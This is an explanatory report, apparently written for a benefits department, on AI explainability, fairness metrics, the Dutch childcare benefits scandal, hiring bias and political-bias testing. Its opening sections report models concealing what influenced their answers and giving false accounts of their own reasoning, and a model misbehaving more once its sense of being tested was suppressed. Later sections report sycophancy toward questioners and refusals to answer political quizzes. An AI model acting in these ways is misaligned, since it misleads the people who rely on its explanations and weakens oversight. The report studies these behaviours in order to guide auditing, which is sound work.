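In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If a caseworker's leading question swayed an AI assistant in 100 cases and the assistant mentioned it at the lower rate, a reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would miss 75 of them.

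Two experiments from March 2026 found higher rates in the reasoning but much lower ones in the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which tested models that anyone can download, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint and only 28.6% of the answers did. The gap was wider still for three of the models in *Lie to Me* (2026):

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
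|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A claimant who reads only the answer would almost never learn what influenced these models. The department should therefore also store the reasoning, where the supplier makes it available, so that a caseworker handling an appeal can read both.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments used different models and hints, and scoring methods greatly affect the results, so the figures don't show that written reasoning became three times as honest. *Lie to Me* applied two scoring methods and reported overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The results differed most for hints in which the user expressed an opinion. Keyword searches also count passing mentions of the hint, which are weaker than an admission that it changed the answer.

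Models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. This is a concern for the department, because a claimant or caseworker who says what she expects to hear is applying social pressure.

The assistant's reasoning is still worth reading because an admission of a bad reason is good grounds for investigating, even though the absence of one doesn't clear the system. The department can also run the hint experiment itself by giving the assistant the same cases with and without a caseworker's opinion, several times each, and counting how often the opinion changes the result. This measures the opinion's influence directly, without relying on the assistant's explanation.

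### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer in the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. A single number usually has no recognisable meaning, because the model represents each concept with many numbers and reuses those numbers for other concepts.

One method, which Anthropic's researchers call attribution graphs, starts by training a more readable model to imitate parts of the original model. Its units, called features, are active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The researchers then trace which features influenced which others in producing an answer. They test the resulting graph by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph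 predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had already released. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, and these led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step.

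The researchers also found that the model gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. It had estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had probably learned to explain addition from human texts and learned to do addition separately.

Anthropic has used related methods in safety testing. In 2025 its researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion of being tested, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often.

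The method is still far from practical for routine inspections. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding even a short one could take hours. The readable system also imitates the original model imperfectly, so a diagram can miss the mechanism that mattered. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the department's supplier probably doesn't have. A developer can use the method to help investigate a suspected fault, but nobody could use it to explain each of 10 million conversations.

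### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explanations added afterwards to complicated models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that such an explanation must be wrong some of the time. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. The person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

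Rudin also argues that making a model readable does not normally require giving up accuracy. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret. Her team's method produced a model that predicts a new arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Her team also built a readable model for a 2018 competition on home-loan data, and it was nearly as accurate as the best complicated ones.

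The argument is limited because these examples all use a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age or debt, to predict outcomes that are hard for any model to predict. Simple models do far worse with photographs, speech or free text. No scorecard could interpret a claimant's description of her living arrangements, so requiring readable models everywhere would rule out having an assistant.

Defenders of complicated models can also point out that small differences in accuracy add up. If a readable model made the wrong decision in one more case per hundred, a department deciding a million claims a year would make 10,000 more mistakes. That would be a serious drawback of using the readable model. But the supplier should have to demonstrate the difference on the department's own cases, since Rudin's examples show that it can be close to zero.

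Readability doesn't guarantee good oversight either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices using a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do but sometimes worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A readable rule can also be unfair. The three-part rule for arrests treats young men differently from young women, although anyone can see this and object.

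For benefits, the department can avoid much of the conflict by leaving entitlement to an ordinary calculator, which can also list the rule behind each refusal. The language model can collect the claimant's facts and explain the result in plain words. The claimant should be able to see and correct these facts before the calculator uses them, because even a readable rule will give the wrong answer if the model has recorded the wrong rent.

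## Building in impartial decisions about people

The benefits department's caseworkers use the assistant's assessments when they decide claims, so if those assessments are less reliable for one group of claimants, that group can lose money. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-documented case of unequal treatment by a benefits authority. An algorithm caused only part of the harm, though people often blame the scandal on it.

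### What went wrong in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any excess. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, it used a risk classification model to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Developers built the model by comparing correct past claims with incorrect ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model gave each claim points for several dozen risk factors, and staff checked the claims with the highest totals without knowing why those claims had scored high.

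One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. Another risk factor was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the developers included to estimate how long someone had been in the country, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament. That made it a proxy, a factor that looks neutral but carries information about nationality, and it would have remained even if the citizenship question had been deleted.

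The ministry pointed out that lacking Dutch citizenship could never get a claim selected by itself. That is a weak defence, because citizenship could still determine whether a borderline claim was selected. Other factors also mattered a great deal. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the letter, shows that 86% of all childcare claimants had a partner, compared with 23% of those the model selected.

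The Netherlands' human rights institute compared how often the authority acted against parents of foreign and Dutch origin. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* gives these ratios:

| Action by the tax authority | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.4 times as often | 5.7 times |
| Selection by a rule for large benefit amounts | 5.6 times | 3.5 times |
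| Fraud investigations aimed at childcare agencies | 16.1 times | Programme ended |
| Routine checks before the final award | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 7.0 times | 5.1 times |

The largest disparity was in the fraud investigations, which started from suspicions about particular childcare agencies. These investigations were not fully independent of the model, because the ministry later discovered that the team involved in opening them could see the model's risk scores. But the table contains no evidence that officials would have been impartial without the model.

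By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Some of those awards are in dispute. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary accepted that a court ruling and press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

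The OECD attributes 26,000 false accusations of fraud to an algorithm, but Dutch government data don't support that. Between 2014 and 2019 the model selected 20,022 childcare claimants, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024. Even if every one of them were a victim, more than half of the 43,753 recognised victims would not be among them. (The data for 2013 are incomplete.)

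The administration did most of the damage after selection. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Amnesty International says the authority automatically applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The label barred them from repaying in instalments. Parents on low incomes often owed the most because they had received the largest benefits.

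The model triggered 26,054 childcare checks. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of them and reduced it in 24%. In about two-thirds of the cases where they stopped it, staff had asked for evidence but never sent a reminder.

The benefits agency later examined 2,400 files to see whether staff had been harsher with people the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports no sign that they were. Among childcare claimants who hadn't fully answered a request for evidence, staff reminded 71 of the 221 selected by the model and 14 of the 197 selected by the rule for large amounts. The agency's own employees reviewed the files, though two outside professors checked the method. The comparison group for rent benefits proved unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether the model had selected the right people.

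So the model caused people of foreign origin to be checked far more often than others, and the administration made the checks so harmful. Selecting people at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but families would still have lost their benefits over a missing signature.

### Three measures of equal treatment

The Dutch institute compared how often the authority selected people from each group. An auditor could instead compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group, or how often a flag turns out to be right. Suppose a system flags claims that may involve an overpayment, and caseworkers later establish the truth about every claim. For each group, the auditor counts:

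- *TP*, overpaid claims that the system flagged
- *FP*, correct claims that the system flagged
- *FN*, overpaid claims that the system missed
- *TN*, correct claims that the system left alone

| Measure | What must be the same in each group | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (*TP* + *FP*) / everyone | The system flags the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*) and *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*) | People with correct claims run the same risk of a false flag, and the system misses the same share of overpayments |
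| Equal meaning of a score | *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) | A flag is equally likely to be right |

The first formula under equal error rates is the false positive rate. If the system gives a score instead of a flag, equal meaning requires that people with the same score are equally likely to have been overpaid, whatever their group.

A claimant whose claim is correct has most reason to care about the false positive rate, since that is her risk of being wrongly flagged. A caseworker needs flags to be equally reliable for every group, or she will have to take them more seriously for some groups than for others. Equal selection rates are the easiest to check because nobody has to establish which claims are correct, but requiring them can penalise a system for detecting a real difference between groups.

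The Dutch figures are sufficient only for comparing selection rates. The tax authority's own findings don't establish whether each claim was valid, because staff treated minor omissions as grounds for stopping a benefit.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each. Half of the claims in Group A are overpaid, compared with 20% in Group B. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the overpaid claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are overpaid.

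| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 500 | 200 |
| Overpaid claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a Group A claimant with a correct claim is four times as likely to get one. The developer need not have used group membership at all, because the difference follows from the arithmetic. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed it in a formula. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, *v* the share of flags that are right and *t* the share of true cases flagged, then

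false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

With *v* and *t* both at 80%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for Group B. If *p* differs between groups, the false positive rates can match only if *v* or *t* also differs, or if the system makes no false flags. For example, if the false positive rate in Group B were also 20%, the system would flag 160 correct claims in that group as well as the 160 overpaid ones, so only half of its flags there would be right.

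Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose each score is a probability, and it is accurate in the sense that 30% of people who score 30% are true cases. The average score in a group must then equal *p*. If true cases score *y* on average and everyone else scores *x*, then

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

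In Group A this gives *x* = 1 − *y*, and in Group B it gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. For *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0, which means perfect prediction. They also proved that a system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. More data or a better algorithm can reduce the conflict but can't remove it unless the system makes no errors.

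### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict lay behind a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, checked the COMPAS risk scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against whether police arrested them again within two years. Its article *Machine Bias* (2016) accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant a similar likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

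| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people rated higher-risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows and Northpointe on the last. Both reported the data correctly. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of Black and white defendants who were later rearrested, and its higher-risk ratings had been right equally often for both groups, the difference in rearrest rates would still have produced false positive rates of about 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. So the gap in error rates isn't enough to show that the formula was biased.

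Northpointe's defence has a weakness too, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant is more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. The scores could then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how many crimes Black defendants commit. The Dutch model had the same problem, since it was trained on the tax authority's past decisions about which claims were incorrect.

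### Repairs and their costs

A developer can try to repair unequal treatment in the data, in the training objective or at the point of decision.

Removing a sensitive factor such as nationality from the data is the most obvious fix, and is often legally required, but it may do little because other factors can act as proxies for it. For example, the Dutch authority's rule for large benefit amounts selected people of foreign origin 5.6 times as often as people of Dutch origin. Removing the proxies as well does more, but many of them, such as income, also contain information the system needs.

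Developers can instead keep the factors and reweight the training examples so that the groups appear to have the same rate of true cases. If Groups A and B are the same size, their combined rate is 35%, so each overpaid claim would count as 0.7 of a claim in Group A and 1.75 claims in Group B. The correct claims would also be reweighted. This is reasonable if the recorded difference comes from biased enforcement. If the difference is real, the model will underestimate overpayments in Group A and overestimate them in Group B.

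Correcting what the model predicts can help more than either. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Finding a better measure takes work. For benefits, caseworkers might have to re-examine thousands of past decisions to separate real overpayments from missing paperwork.

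Changing the training objective makes the price of equality explicit. Developers usually train a model to minimise its errors, and they can add a penalty for the gap between groups:

total = error rate + *λ* × gap in false positive rates

Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of cases with a gap of 15 percentage points, and another makes errors in 12% with a gap of 5 points. Training favours the more accurate model if *λ* is below 0.2 and the more equal one if *λ* is above 0.2. An engineer who sets *λ* at 0.2 has decided that narrowing the gap by ten points is worth two more errors per hundred claims. That decision directly affects claimants, but it is easy to overlook in a settings file.

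The third repair keeps the model unchanged but uses a different cut-off score for each group. The department could raise Group A's cut-off to reduce its false positive rate from 20% to 5%. Suppose this removes 75 of the 100 false flags but also 150 of the 400 correct ones. The two groups would then have the same false positive rate, but the system would miss half the overpayments in Group A and only a fifth in Group B. In Group A, 91% of flags would be correct, compared with 80% in Group B.

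In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated from the Broward County data that requiring equal false positive rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, compared with detaining the same number of people under a single cut-off.

Separate cut-offs also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which may be illegal. The American Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Dutch law allows direct differences in treatment by race only in the exceptions it lists.

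All these repairs require the developer to know or estimate who belongs to which group. A department that never records ethnicity can't calculate error rates by ethnicity. Under strict conditions, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but claimants may reasonably be reluctant to give it to an authority that checks them for fraud.

In the Dutch case, a cheaper fix would have helped people in every group. If staff had telephoned families before stopping a benefit and reclaimed only the amount overpaid, a false flag would have taken a few minutes of a family's time. The benefits department should make these changes before adjusting its model, because they reduce the harm of every false flag, including those caused by biases nobody has found.

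### Language models that screen job applicants

Language models make bias harder to predict, because developers don't choose the factors that influence the models' decisions. Researchers usually test hiring models by giving them the same CV under different names and comparing the results. This measures whether the name changes the outcome, whereas New York City's compulsory audits compare selection rates among real applicants.

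Four experiments from 2025 used invented or altered CVs:

| Experiment | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| An, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* | Five models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random | Higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men; differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
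| Rozado, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* | 22 models chose between pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, across 70 professions | The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* | Several commercial and open models decided whom to interview, with realistic details about the employer | Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates |
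| Wilson, Sim and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI* | 528 people chose candidates with advice from a simulated AI that had racial preferences | People favoured the group that the AI favoured up to 90% of the time |

In the first three experiments, the models tended to favour women. But An and colleagues found that models disadvantaged Black men, while Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates. The experiments used different models and instructions, so both findings could be right. An employer can't assume that a model is biased in the familiar direction, and a fixed correction based on one experiment could make another system more biased.

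Rozado also found that the models chose the candidate listed first in 63.5% of comparisons, a stronger preference than the one for women. An employer could cancel this out by running each comparison in both orders.

Karvonen and Marks found that simple warnings against discrimination, which had seemed to work in artificial tests, failed once the model's instructions included a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to be highly selective. They had more success when they neutralised patterns associated with race and gender in the model's internal calculations. Differences between groups then usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. Most employers can't use this method because they rent a model whose internals they can't access.

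The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives reason not to rely on human review. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice, or advice from an AI with no racial preference, but they followed biased advice when they received it. The simulated preferences were sometimes extreme, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for ordinary hiring software. Still, a caseworker who approves the benefits assistant's assessments could be influenced just as easily.

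Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems an employer would buy now. A buyer should repeat the name test on its own system and vacancies, with enough CVs. If the system shortlists about 20% of applicants, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points takes roughly 6,300 CVs per group, although comparing the same CV under two names can reduce that number. Even if the test found no difference, other kinds of bias would remain untested. A system could ignore names and still reject everyone with a gap in employment, which would affect many mothers.

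### Who chooses the measure

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent it. *Standardised bias?* points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. A technical specification, CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), already covers systems that sort people into categories or predict a number.

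The draft European standard prEN 18283 is broader. It covers how to manage bias, including bias from training data and from design choices such as the algorithm, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. DIN planned to issue its edition of the draft in November 2026. The scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. This gives them a large say in which differences count as a problem, much as the draft on risk management lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

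Engineers have good reason to think that impartiality can be built into a system. Once someone has chosen a measure and how large a gap between groups to allow, engineers can train the system to meet that target, test it on thousands of cases and check it again after every update. Officials are much harder to test, and in the Dutch case the largest disparity was in investigations that the model had not selected. A department that refuses to set any numerical target won't be more impartial, and it will find it harder to notice its own unequal treatment of people.

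Critics can answer that the hard part is deciding whose errors matter most, which has to happen before the engineering. Proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues show that no system can meet every reasonable measure of fairness at once. The law doesn't reduce the decision to a number either. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens found grounds to suspect indirect discrimination even in the routine checks, where the ratios were only 1.6 and 1.2, because the difference persisted. The tax authority could still try to justify the difference in individual cases by showing that it served a legitimate aim, was suitable and necessary, and did not harm people's interests too much.

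In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. A halt would prevent a model from repeating past discrimination at scale, but the authority would still need some way to choose whom to check, and the rule for large amounts was far from neutral. Random checks would treat everyone alike, but they would find fewer overpayments and subject more people with correct claims to a check for each overpayment found.

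Both sides are partly right. Engineers can meet a chosen measure, but they have no special authority to choose it. For fraud checks, the benefits department should give most weight to equal false positive rates, because people with correct claims suffer most from a false flag. If it used the assistant to find people missing out on housing support, overlooking someone would be the worse error, so it should compare how many eligible people the assistant misses in each group. Ministers should make these choices publicly, after consulting claimants and before the supplier reports its results.

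## Building in impartial answers on political questions

An auditor can count a fraud check's mistakes for each group because caseworkers can eventually find out whether a claim was overpaid. Claimants will also ask the assistant whether the government should cut housing support. That question has no correct answer for the auditor to check against, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what is fair.

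An impartial chatbot could be one that treats mirrored requests from opposing sides alike, gives each side's case in terms its own supporters accept, or states the facts accurately whichever side they favour. These aims can conflict, for example when one person asks for a leaflet arguing that cutting housing support gets people into work, another asks for a leaflet arguing that it pushes people into debt, and good research supports only the claim about debt.

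If the assistant treats the requests alike, it writes two equally confident leaflets, and the first is misleading. If it puts accuracy first, it adds a warning to the first leaflet only, and the person who asked for it may feel her side was treated worse. Adding the same warning to both would cast doubt on the sound finding in the second. The assistant could instead give the argument that many supporters of cuts care about most, perhaps that people who pay their own rent shouldn't also pay other people's. Those supporters would recognise the argument as their own, but she asked for a different leaflet.

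A government service should put accuracy first, because claimants act on what they read. The other two aims matter most for questions that the facts don't settle.

### Tests by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

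The comparison may have favoured Claude. Anthropic ran its own models with the instructions from its chat website, which it had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. GPT-5 also graded the answers and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the original grader, on 92% of pairs. Human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise, though two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

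OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader model checks each answer separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

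OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 for bias, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, with charged liberal questions producing the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in 100 were political, that rate could be as high as 1%.

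Both companies concentrated on American politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules to other languages and found that a model's neutrality varies with the language of the prompt. The benefits department would therefore have to repeat any such test in each language its claimants use.

### Ratings by people of different parties

Researchers can also ask the public to judge whether answers are slanted. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in seven of the eight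 companies' models.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they approved of an answer, and grouped them by their position on the issue instead of their party. Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of a one-sided answer, 68% and 65% approve of an answer that gives both cases, and 30% of each side approve of a refusal. The refusal has the most equal ratings, but the researchers' definition, "maximum equal approval", rules it out because both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases. The definition then selects that answer over the one-sided one, because the gap in approval is 3 points instead of 40.

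One study took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit and collected ratings of AI answers from 7,434 Americans. The unprompted answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by under 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took only their own side. It is therefore possible to write answers that both sides accept, at least on the issues tested.

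Approval is still a poor test of accuracy. In the housing example, people who reject the research on debt would probably mark down an answer that reports it correctly. Stray and colleagues limited this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, and avoiding factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. The department can't avoid them, because claimants will also ask how much fraud there is and who commits it.

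### The weakness of political questionnaires

Many older studies gave chatbots questionnaires that political scientists or websites had designed for people, such as the Political Compass, which places respondents on an economic scale and a social one. These questionnaires are cheap to run, but the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most of the models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly influenced their positions.

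The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied only the questioner's stated identity across 30,990 responses from six models. They concluded that the questionnaires partly measure sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Some models refuse to answer, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did when given two political quizzes in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*.

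Even a stable score would be hard to interpret, because a questionnaire's designers choose where its centre lies. A left-right scale can also hide unequal treatment, since advice that favours particular parties across the spectrum could look balanced on average. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots giving voting advice in Denmark disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some never suggested the Conservatives or Venstre, the country's main liberal party, as a first choice.

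### Why the results differ

The Washington Post put political questions to six leading models in 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. For three companies, the results of the four tests compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's paired requests, 2025 | Slant perceived by users, 2025 | Approval by each side, 2026 | Washington Post, 2026 |
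|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% even-handed | Least slanted, close to neutral | Liberal lean | Usually gave both sides |
| xAI (Grok) | 96% even-handed | Second most left-leaning | No liberal lean on average | Leaned left more often than not |
| OpenAI | 89% even-handed | Most left-leaning | Liberal lean | Most skewed answers |

The companies had released new models between these tests, which could explain some of the disagreement. The tests also involve different tasks. Most of Anthropic's paired prompts are requests for help with one side's case. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still answer yes when asked whether to abolish it. Grok could therefore do well on paired requests and still seem left-leaning to the public.

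In Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a reprint of the Washington Post article, Anthropic said the newspaper's tests, which used direct political questions, did not reflect how most people use its product, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic's point matters for estimating how often users see a biased answer, but it is a weak defence of the answers themselves, because a user who asks a direct question deserves a fair reply.

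The independent studies are better evidence that models' unprompted answers tend to lean left, because members of the public with different views judged the answers and the researchers were not selling a model. The companies' tests are more useful for finding the specific fault an engineer needs to fix.

### Changing how a model answers

Developers can train a model to follow a written description of the behaviour they want. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

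A quicker method is to add instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Hall and his colleagues found that when they told models to take a neutral stance, people thought the answers were less biased and of higher quality. But these instructions apply only where someone has added them. Businesses that license Claude don't have to follow the political standards Anthropic sets for its own website, so the department would need to write its own instructions.

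Developers can also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and used them to write the sample answers for its bias test. Outsiders can then compare a model's answers with the published rules, and object to the rules themselves.

All three methods can overcorrect. Claude Opus 4.1 included opposing views in 46% of its answers in Anthropic's test, which would annoy someone who asked for a persuasive essay. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked models 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. The researchers wanted direct answers but acknowledged that this choice was subjective. Harrison also reports Hall's concern that a neutral stance could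 reinforce the status quo.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of selling it language models. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires models to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

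The order says the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. The first model was inaccurate, and a paired test should catch the second model's behaviour. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Supporters can also point to the independent studies, in which even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. The order does not apply to private sales, and it lets suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions or test results.

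The main objection is that the order takes a side while requiring neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. How far these explain unequal outcomes is partly a factual question. A model that reports evidence of racial discrimination in hiring could satisfy the first principle, yet an official could think it broke the second. A defender can answer that the order forbids manipulating answers, not reporting evidence, but officials would have to decide which a model had done.

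The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice that December. Agencies must ask suppliers for their usage policy, a system card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for bias tests, such as paired prompts. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

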